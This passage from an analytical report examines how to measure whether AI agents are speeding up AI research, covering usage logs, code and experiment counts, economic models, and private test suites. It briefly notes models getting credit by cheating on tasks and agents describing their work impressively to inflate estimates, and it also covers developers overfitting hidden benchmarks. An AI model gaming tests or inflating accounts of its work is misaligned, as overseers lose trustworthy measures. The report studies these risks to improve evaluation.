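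The quadrupling in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time less than doubled over the same period. One figure is a median and the other an average, so typical researchers may have been catching up with the heaviest users. But an hour of running time may also have become more expensive, because agents used more tokens per hour or because newer models have higher prices.

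The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that median daily spending jumped in late July, rising from roughly $150 to $600 in a month. Willison's best guess was that staff had just received the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, usage records respond very quickly to a new model, but they don't separate a rise in useful work from a rise in the price of each token.

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, as if each researcher had one agent running day and night. In October it was nearly two. Running several agents at once has also become normal, with more than two thirds of researchers averaging a daily peak of at least four. But OpenAI's September count included subagents, which an agent starts by itself, so a researcher could reach four with a single request.

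The 3.1 agent-workdays measure how long agents ran, which can differ greatly from how much labor they contributed. An agent might do a week's work in an hour, or spend eight hours on an approach that fails. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the number of agent-workdays would halve, even though the agents had become more useful. OpenAI describes them as agent-workdays "of effort", which makes it sound as if its research staff had grown to 4.1 times its size. On Cotra's simple assumptions, that much extra labor would double the rate of algorithmic progress, but running time doesn't establish that OpenAI gained that much labor. OpenAI's researchers also still complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

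Some of OpenAI's other records are better evidence of what agents have replaced. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Better infrastructure could explain part of these declines, but it is hard to see how wasted tokens would reduce requests for help.

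### How often agents succeed

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those whose outcome was unclear. From March to October, success without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

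These figures measure research more directly than running time does, because an agent that wastes eight hours doesn't raise them. However, they cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome the classifier could determine. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents.

That could matter a lot, because success varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they delegated four checks for every coding task instead, it would rise to 68%, even if the agents had not improved.

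The bias can also go the other way. When a better model arrives, people may try it on harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even though the model improved. OpenAI could separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks by publishing the success rate for each kind of task, or by recalculating the October rate with the mix of tasks from March.

Agents also sometimes need people's help to succeed. In the six months or so before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention might take ten seconds or an hour of a researcher's time.

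### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can't read these logs, but they can study public code. Some agents add a line to each commit (a saved change to the code) that names the agent as a co-author, so anyone can calculate the share of public commits with such a line. This measure misses AI-written code when people turn the line off or paste the code in from a chatbot, and a corrected typo counts as much as a new program. It also leaves out most of the code at AI companies, which is private.

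Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would be a poor guide to productivity. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

Epoch AI instead tried to estimate how much work the code represented. It studied the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need for each merged pull request, and Epoch used the median estimate. It divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had worked on the pull request, then added up each person's hours for each day.

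The share of these contributor-days that represented more than 24 hours of unassisted work rose from about 1% in the second half of 2025 to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. The share was 2% in the second quarter of 2025, but that figure is less reliable because the repository was new and had only 101 contributor-days, so the 2% represents just two contributor-days.

The level is less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the pull requests by size in much the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. By the models' estimates, about 25% of contributor-days came to at least 12 hours and 8% came to more than 24. If the true times were twice the estimates, about 25% of days would come to at least 24 hours.

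Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved because, as with METR's dashboard, engineers without AI wouldn't have made some of these changes at all. The other three quarters of contributor-days each represent less than 12 hours of unassisted work, which implies a speed uplift below 1.5 for someone who works eight hours. That inference doesn't hold if people spent part of the day on private code or in meetings. Still, these engineers build a coding agent for a living, so one might have expected more days with over 12 hours' worth of unassisted work.

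### Scientists outside the AI companies

AI companies also classify their customers' sessions. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for across the economy. In its September 2025 edition, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT's users*, the share of scientific tasks had risen from 6.3% to 7.2%, and the share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task from 27% to 39%. A later study from the same programme, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), analysed 207,000 research sessions and compared how much scientists use Claude for each task with what it can do.

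Google's study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), drew on about 15 million interactions with its Gemini models. To find the scientific ones, the researchers used a classifier to remove personal and educational use, kept only the occupations where research is concentrated, and used another classifier to pick out the scientific work within them. Scientists' share of Gemini use was larger than their share of employment.

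Chatbot records miss much of the AI that scientists use, though. The same study surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said they used specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as coding assistants. They also reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI output. We would expect this if AI speeds up the early stages of research but not experiments.

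In OpenAI's study of 1,819 scientists, Liao and colleagues calculated each scientist's shares of messages by task and then averaged them, so that every scientist counted equally. Reading made up 28% of messages and writing 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026). Scientists reported the largest gains on other tasks. Survey respondents thought that without AI, coding would have taken nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long.

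智东西 also reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. Scientists were counted if they sent at least three such messages during the study. The average participant sent about 320 scientific messages, so three would be less than 1% of a typical scientist's use. In 23% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to suggest research questions, and in most of the rest they brought a question or an idea of their own. These figures don't show how many of the ideas were good. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao told Nature it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

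The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. This looks much higher than Google's result, since saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speed uplift of only about 1.2. The two figures are compatible if the 1.9 applies only to tasks done with AI, because someone who spends just under eight hours a week on such tasks at 1.9 times the usual speed saves seven hours. The difference could also arise because OpenAI's participants had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

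### Does more use mean faster research?

AI use can grow for reasons that have little to do with faster research, such as lower prices. If the price of a token halves and people respond by using three times as many, most of the extra tokens probably go to jobs that weren't worth doing at the old price.

Growth in use isn't specific to research, either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, the company's median token use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Use grew fastest in research, but a large part of the rise seems to reflect a switch from chatbots to agents throughout the company. The increase in the legal department doesn't mean that its lawyers became 13 times as productive.

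People may also inflate their AI use because they are rewarded for it, as with Amazon's token leaderboard. Reporting the median partly protects against this. Suppose 100 researchers each use three agent-workdays a day, and five of them start leaving 20 extra agents running around the clock. Each of the five adds 60 agent-workdays, so the average doubles from three to six, while the median stays at three. But the median would rise too if managers pressed everyone to use more AI.

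OpenAI sells the agents, so it has a commercial reason to like high figures. Its post *The work now within reach*, about what its models can do for businesses, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but OpenAI might have been slower to publish one that showed its own researchers using Codex less.

Low use would be more informative than high use. If a lab's records showed that most of its researchers rarely used its agents, it would be hard to believe that AI was making their work several times faster. High use is compatible with almost any speedup, including none.

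### Who holds the logs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that direct evidence about faster AI development has to come from inside AI companies. This is clearly true of usage records, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report "unusually granular", but the report's charts don't let readers check how the classifier labelled a session or what the uncertain cases looked like. Its measures of agent use also cover most, but not all, of the use at OpenAI.

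Protecting participants' privacy makes the results harder to check. In the study of scientists, OpenAI's team saw only the classifier's labels and never read the messages, so no person could verify the labels. Epoch's Codex study is much easier to check because the code is public and Epoch published its instructions to the models. Anyone could repeat it with different models or have engineers estimate a sample by hand.

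Internal logs contain trade secrets, so a company is unlikely to publish them, but it could let an outside auditor label a random sample of sessions. With 400 sessions, the auditor could estimate the classifier's error rate to within about five percentage points. That would be precise enough to check a rise in task success from 23% to 46%, but not to tell whether planning made up 1% or 3% of use.

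## What do counts of code and experiments show?

Merged code and finished experiments are products of the work, so counts of them are closer to research results than records of AI use, which can show an agent running all day even if it produced nothing worth keeping. Companies can also collect these counts automatically. But it is unclear how much an extra line of code or an extra experiment adds to research.

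### The published figures

Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per person by the second quarter of 2026, but its article gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The difference is small. Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, and Kwa puts it at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline by 30% at most.

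The choice of whom to count could matter more. Anthropic divides the lines by the number of people who have authored code in the past twelve months. If 100 people merge 100 lines a day each and another 100 only fix a typo once a year, the average is about 50 lines. If the second group stops contributing, the average rises to 100 within a year, although nobody is writing more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have happened at Anthropic, and salespeople who took up coding would probably pull the average down. The figure is also a mean, so a few people who run many agents could account for a lot of the rise, although Anthropic describes the figure as the output of "the typical engineer".

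By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If total output per person was eight times the old level, the rest would be up to 1.6 times as much code as each person used to write in total. It seems unlikely that people were typing more than before. Anthropic says the rest includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that its tracking misses. If generated files are a larger share of the code than they used to be, they inflate the eightfold figure.

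OpenAI counts experiments as well as code. Its September report says that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest monthly level since tracking began in January 2025. Its November report charts both counts. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) writes that a naive reading of the code chart would suggest researchers had become eight times as productive, but doubts that productivity follows lines of code so closely. Grendel1209 reads the experiment chart as showing that experiments per researcher have almost completely levelled out.

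### From code to research output

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and now produce eight times as much code. How much more research they can do depends on whether they can use the extra code.

If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78. If every project also needs a fixed mix of code and other work, researchers then finish 1.78 times as many projects and write 1.78 times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double both. But Anthropic's eightfold figure is for the amount of code, not the speed of writing it, so if the mix were fixed, at least six of every eight lines would contribute nothing to research.

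A fixed mix is probably too strict, because researchers can use extra code to save other kinds of work, for example by building a tool that sorts through results they used to read by hand. The Cobb-Douglas form allows for this. With equal shares for code and other work, each doubling of code raises research output by 41%, so eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.5 = 2.83.

Both calculations assume that the extra code doesn't slow down the rest of the work, but Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. If review took 10% of engineers' time in 2024, reading every line of eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80%. Claude now does part of this review, checking every proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past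 incidents on claude.ai, so people still have plenty to check.

### Kwa's argument from the eightfold figure

Kwa argues that the true answer is close to 2.83 even if Cobb-Douglas doesn't describe exactly how code and other work combine. Kwa uses a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is higher when more of one kind of work can more easily make up for less of the other. At *σ* = 0 the mix is fixed, and *σ* = 1 gives Cobb-Douglas.

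Let *β* be the share of time spent coding before AI, *g* the factor by which AI speeds up coding, *U* the uplift in a researcher's total output and *M* the increase in the amount of code. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g* or *σ*, but the company has published *M*. With *β* = 0.5 and *σ* = 2, for example, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2. The only value of *g* that then gives *M* = 8 is about 4.8, so *U* is about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

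| Elasticity *σ* | How much faster coding has become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When extra code is of little use, researchers write eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. They move most of their time into coding when extra code is very useful, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same amount of code. Kwa considers values of *σ* below 0.5 implausible because staff would have to code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it.

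Kwa acknowledges that this stability is partly luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when *M* is near 7.4, or *e*². If Anthropic's staff were merging 20 times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at *σ* = 0.5 and 6.0 at *σ* = 2. Kwa's extrapolation put the increase above tenfold by the end of June 2026, so the amount of code may soon be a much weaker guide to uplift than it was in the spring.

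The estimate also depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes 50%, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas version, 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3. Uplift falls below 2 if coding took less than a third of the time. Anthropic could narrow the range a lot by publishing how its researchers divided their time in 2024.

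### How much of the extra code is useful?

Kwa's equations treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024. But the newer code could take more lines to do the same thing, or serve purposes that hardly matter. In another version of the model, AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

METR's first randomized trial provides some evidence that AI makes code longer. Ten developers submitted code both with and without AI, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by Kwa's central figure of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold after correcting for length, and the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Code per person went from 2.5 times the baseline in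 late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was probably writing most of the code by the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose. This argument is reasonable for the increase from 2.5 to 8, but the earlier rise to 2.5 could still include a lot of padding.

METR's own staff have used AI to write code that hardly matters, for example to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that such work can't be completely worthless. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast and someone chooses to do it, it should be worth at least 1/25 as much as the code they would otherwise have written by hand in the same time. The argument holds only if people choose sensibly, and Kwa accepts that they may not, because writing code with AI is fun.

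Code can also be valuable without being research. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of API error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. It helped Anthropic's customers, but fewer API errors would probably do little to improve the next model. Anthropic counts code from across the company, so an increase in product work looks the same as an increase in research.

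Under Cobb-Douglas with equal shares, uplift falls below 2 if the eightfold rise in code is worth less than a fourfold rise in code of the old kind. This doesn't require extreme assumptions. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise is worth only a 2.7-fold rise in the old kind, and the uplift is 1.6. This calculation may count some of the waste twice, because the model already assumes that extra code becomes less valuable as researchers write more of it.

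Kwa takes the way staff spend their time as evidence of what is valuable, but the model can't show whether that is right. Someone who thinks research needs a fairly fixed mix of code and other work could conclude from the same figures that staff are writing too much code. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of 2.5. The total could be higher, since AI may also help with reading, planning and analysis. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

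Kwa's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Greenblatt's model, described earlier, also accounts for computing power. In that model, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### Why experiments are closer to research

To complete an experiment, researchers have to choose a question, write the code and get it to run. If they complete more experiments, then the gains in coding weren't lost in the other steps. OpenAI says much of its research aims to integrate improvements into its main models, so an idea that succeeds in an experiment also has to work at scale and get through a large training run without serious bugs.

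The main difficulty is that the number of experiments also depends on computing power. OpenAI warns that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, and Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year. A lab with three times as much can run three times as many experiments per person without any help from AI, if its staff and the size of its experiments stay the same.

The size of experiments can change quickly too. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a powerful class of models, because of early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by about 2%. If experiments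 on the other models were smaller, researchers could run more of them with the same chips, and the safety restriction might partly explain August's record. OpenAI hasn't published the experiment sizes needed to check this.

### Adjusting for computing power, size and usefulness

A company could publish a few more numbers to make its count easier to interpret. The figures below are invented and describe a lab with 100 researchers in two quarters.

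| Measure | First quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for experiments | 1,000 chip-days | 2,000 chip-days | 2 times |
| Experiments | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| Average size of an experiment | 1 chip-day | 0.67 chip-days | 0.67 times |
| Experiments per chip-day | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| Experiments that changed a decision | 200 (20%) | 300 (10%) | 1.5 times |
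| Changed decisions per chip-day | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.75 times |

The lab could truthfully announce that each researcher runs three times as many experiments. But the experiments are a third smaller, which accounts for all of the increase per chip-day, and the lab now learns less from each chip-day than before. This decline doesn't prove that AI is useless to the lab, because the best ideas may have taken little compute to test and the later ones more.

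An experiment's size matters because results from small experiments don't always carry over to large models. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and a count of experiments would still give each one full weight.

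Whether an experiment changed a decision is probably the most informative of these measures and the hardest to record. An experiment that rules out a bad idea should count, since it saves the work of pursuing it. Researchers could write down before each run what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If both answers are the same, the experiment can't change the decision. Writing this down would take a minute or two per experiment, which may be too much when agents start hundreds of them.

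METR (2026) considers it difficult to map code production to research productivity, and proposes counting the costs of tokens, experiments and labor together. This would help when AI saves one resource by using more of another. For example, a team that finds an improvement in half the working time but needs four times as many experiments has become faster, though not necessarily more efficient.

### What does it mean if experiments level off?

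Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's flat count of experiments is evidence against METR's conclusions about Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers use about ten times as much AI as in July. If AI were nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress, we should see a large effect at OpenAI too, unless the two companies have entirely different strategies.

The flat count of experiments is a good reason not to treat eight times the code as eight times the research, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Labs often need larger experiments as their models grow. For example, a lab might spend half its computing power on experiments that are each a thousandth the size of its largest training run. If that run grows in proportion to the lab's computing power, the number of experiments will stay the same however many chips the lab buys. AI could still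 help researchers choose better experiments and avoid failed ones, and a team that became very good at predicting results might even run fewer. But if computing power does limit the number of experiments, most of the extra code can't lead to additional ones, and AI has to contribute by making each experiment more valuable.

### Software releases and scientific papers

Anthropic reports that GitHub users made about a billion commits in 2025, and that by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Finished software doesn't seem to have grown in the same way, though we would expect a large rise if AI produced proportionally more of everything. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, reports that in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of the stages of software production, AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of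 GitHub releases far less.

Some of the difference may come from larger releases, since a team that ships once a month can put more into each version. A release also requires testing, documentation and deciding what users want, and AI may speed up these tasks less than coding. Either way, a company that knew only its line count would greatly overestimate the increase in software it shipped.

Brand looked for a similar pattern in science, using about 20 years of records from the preprint server arXiv and the full text of around 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years. The other large categories showed at most a slight, recent acceleration, limited to a few fields. Even the growth in AI papers may be due more to researchers studying language models than to researchers using them, since over 40% of the computer science papers in the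 sample mentioned them.

Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 did appear on more papers each year. This increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so larger teams seem to explain it. Papers didn't contain noticeably more figures, tables or theorems. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 mathematical proofs, expecting fewer mistakes if authors were using AI to check their work before posting. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years.

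This is fairly good evidence that AI had not caused a broad surge in published science by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use better models and more computing power than most academics and don't publish much of their work. Papers also take months or years to complete, so a search published in June 2026 would mostly miss the effect of that year's agents. And a paper with an important result counts the same as a paper with a trivial one. Brand had an AI model judge whether theorems had become more novel or important, and it found no change, but Brand doesn't put much trust in that test.

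### How easily can people and agents inflate the counts?

All of these counts can rise without any increase in research, but some are much easier to inflate than others.

| Count | Easy way to raise it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Split one change into several | Almost none |
| Lines of code | Write longer code or unnecessary tests | People who read the code and object |
| Experiments | Run many small variations of the same test | Limited computing power |
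| Experiments that changed a decision | Call routine choices decisions | Predictions written before the run |
| Software releases | Release smaller updates more often | Users and testers who have to keep up |

Line counts can be inflated without anyone intending it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding but doesn't stop a model from habitually writing more code than it needs to. As people stop reading most of the code, they also notice less of the padding.

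Splitting a change into five pull requests doesn't add any lines, so line counts are harder to inflate this way than pull request counts. Estimates of the work involved, like those in the Codex study by Epoch AI, can also limit the problem. Epoch used titles to find and remove six of the 7,524 pull requests that would have counted the same work twice. Splitting could still raise the total, because the AI models that estimated the hours were given only one pull request at a time. If they allowed half an hour per pull request for understanding the problem, splitting one change into five would add two hours. The models also relied partly on titles, descriptions and commit messages, which coding agents often write, so an agent that describes its work impressively might get a higher estimate.

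Needless experiments use more computing power than needless code, and researchers who share a limited supply of chips have a reason to complain about waste. This makes a count of experiments harder to inflate, but least so when the experiments are very small. A researcher who once chose five settings to test might now ask an agent to try 200, each in a much smaller experiment. Experiments per researcher would rise 40-fold, and experiments per unit of computing power would rise even more if the 200 runs together used less of it than the original five.

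## Can private test suites warn early without becoming targets?

A test can give earlier warning than counts of code and experiments, which can rise only after staff have started to use a model. Private test suites are designed to keep this advantage of public benchmarks while making the tasks hard to train on. An evaluator writes new tasks, keeps them off the web, runs the models itself and releases only overall scores, so a developer learns how well its model did but not where it failed.

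METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved:

1. METR sets up access to the model and studies how it behaves.
2. It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software that gives the model its tools.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, or about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got credit by cheating, and correct the scores.

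This takes at least one to two weeks, compared with more than six months for METR's second randomized trial.

### Who keeps the secret

| Holder of the tasks | What it can hide | How the tasks might reach people who train models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unwelcome results and the number of versions it tested | Colleagues in the same company |
| Independent evaluator | Badly designed tasks and grading errors | The developer's servers, or staff and contractors who change jobs |
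| Government institute | Entire results, if it classifies them | The same routes, and other agencies or companies it works with |

A developer can test a model earliest, even halfway through training, but has the most to gain from a convenient result. An independent evaluator has less reason to bias the result but needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models. For a risk report in the first half of 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic would also suit a hidden test. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to tell readers that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it.

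A government institute could get legal powers to demand access, and it is used to keeping secrets. But it could also withhold a result for political reasons, and outsiders might never learn that a test had taken place. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report several other measures of automation to governments confidentially, with totals for the whole industry perhaps made public. Totals would protect each company's secrets but hide which company was moving fastest.

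### How hidden tasks leak

A model has to be given a task to attempt it, so if the developer hosts the model, every attempt sends the task through the developer's servers. METR runs each task six times per model. When it tests open-weight models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting providers that support keeping no data. An evaluator can't inspect a host's servers, so it has to trust any promise not to keep the tasks. The prompts needn't contain the grading code, but a developer who kept the prompts could write its own grading code.

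Evaluators have to describe their tests so that people can interpret the scores, but descriptions and example tasks reveal the format. METR, for example, says that its tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which software can grade. A developer who knows this can write thousands of similar problems and train on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where labs have deliberately sought improvement and answers are easy to check. The gains may be real, but the developer is still optimizing for the measure, even without having seen the tasks.

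Information about private tasks can also leak through people. METR hires professionals to attempt its tasks so that it can measure how long they take, and those professionals see the same tasks the models will. Staff also move between evaluators and developers. METR recruited the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025. Moving from a developer to an evaluator leaks nothing about the tasks, but someone who moved from an evaluator to a developer would remember what kinds of problem defeated the models, even without taking any files.

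### The best of many tries

A developer can also learn from the scores alone. Suppose it submits *k* equally good versions of a model and announces the best score. If each version has a probability *p* of passing each of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On average, the best score will exceed *p* by roughly √(2 ln *k*) standard errors.

With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. For 20 versions, √(2 ln 20) is 2.45, which gives an excess of 12 points. The formula overestimates the excess when *k* is small, so the last column gives the average excess for normally distributed errors.

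| Versions tested | Excess by the formula | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points | 16 points |

A developer with 20 equally good versions could therefore announce a score of about 59% for a model whose true rate is 50%, without cheating or seeing any of the tasks.

Running each task several times helps if the luck comes from random variation between runs. METR found that on tasks roughly matched to GPT-5's ability, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If 20 versions of a model shared that pattern on 100 tasks, with a 50% chance of passing each task in the mixed third, running each task six times would cut the excess to about 2 points. But different versions may have learned to solve different tasks, and more runs can't average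 out those differences.

The error can grow much faster if the developer uses each score to decide what to try next. Suppose someone submits 100 lists of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question. The combined list will score about 60%, although the person would still get only about 50% on new questions. The best of the 100 original lists would score only about 54%.

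Blum and Hardt (2015) observe in *The Ladder* that, in the worst case, the error on an ordinary competition leaderboard like Kaggle's grows with the square root of the number of submissions. But when they analysed the submissions to a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting to the hidden examples. Developers also don't submit random guesses for programming tasks that take a week. The realistic danger is that a developer makes dozens of small changes to a model and keeps each one that seemed to raise the hidden score.

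### Giving away less with each score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how an evaluator can reuse hidden data safely. In the Thresholdout method, the developer has practice data and the evaluator has hidden data of the same kind. An algorithm compares the developer's results on the two. If they are close, it reports only that. If they differ, it reports the hidden-data score with random noise added. A developer whose results hold up therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden data. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

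Their other method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model scores at least 70%. Ten such answers have at most 1,024 possible combinations. So if any one analysis, chosen in advance, had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, a developer who adapts to the ten answers has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled. This could suit early warning well, since an evaluator may only need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

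Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, keeps a public leaderboard but ignores small gains:

1. The organizer sets a margin, such as 2 percentage points.
2. It compares each new score with the participant's best so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, the organizer publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old best.

With *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (ln *k* / *n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that error by about a quarter, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error rises tenfold. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(ln *k* / *n*).

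The protection is weaker if one participant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, with the Ladder, the number of test examples has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submitted models under several names would have the same advantage.

These methods suit competitions with many thousands of test examples. For 100 submissions and 200 tasks, the Ladder's formula gives an error bound of 28 percentage points before any constant factor, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. An evaluator with a few hundred expensive tasks probably does better with simpler rules, such as scoring each model once and publishing the number of versions tested. It could also copy Kaggle, which ranks final entries on a second hidden test set whose scores competitors don't see during the competition.

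### How METR's tasks became too easy

METR's time horizons are a good test of how long a partly private suite lasts. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to it. It then fits a curve for each model, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It isn't the length of time for which a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

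To locate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on a handful of failures. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a test can't separate a really good model from an extremely good one if both get full marks.

In autumn 2025, most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR was already building longer ones because models could do many of the existing tasks. *METR time horizons* reports that an update added some longer tasks, but the suite was soon unable to measure the newest models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours).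 At one doubling every four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

About 14 months after METR introduced the method, the suite could no longer give precise measurements, just as models reached the level at which people most wanted them. It still gave some warning. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March the result for Opus 4.6 had already made that look too low.

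### What outsiders can check

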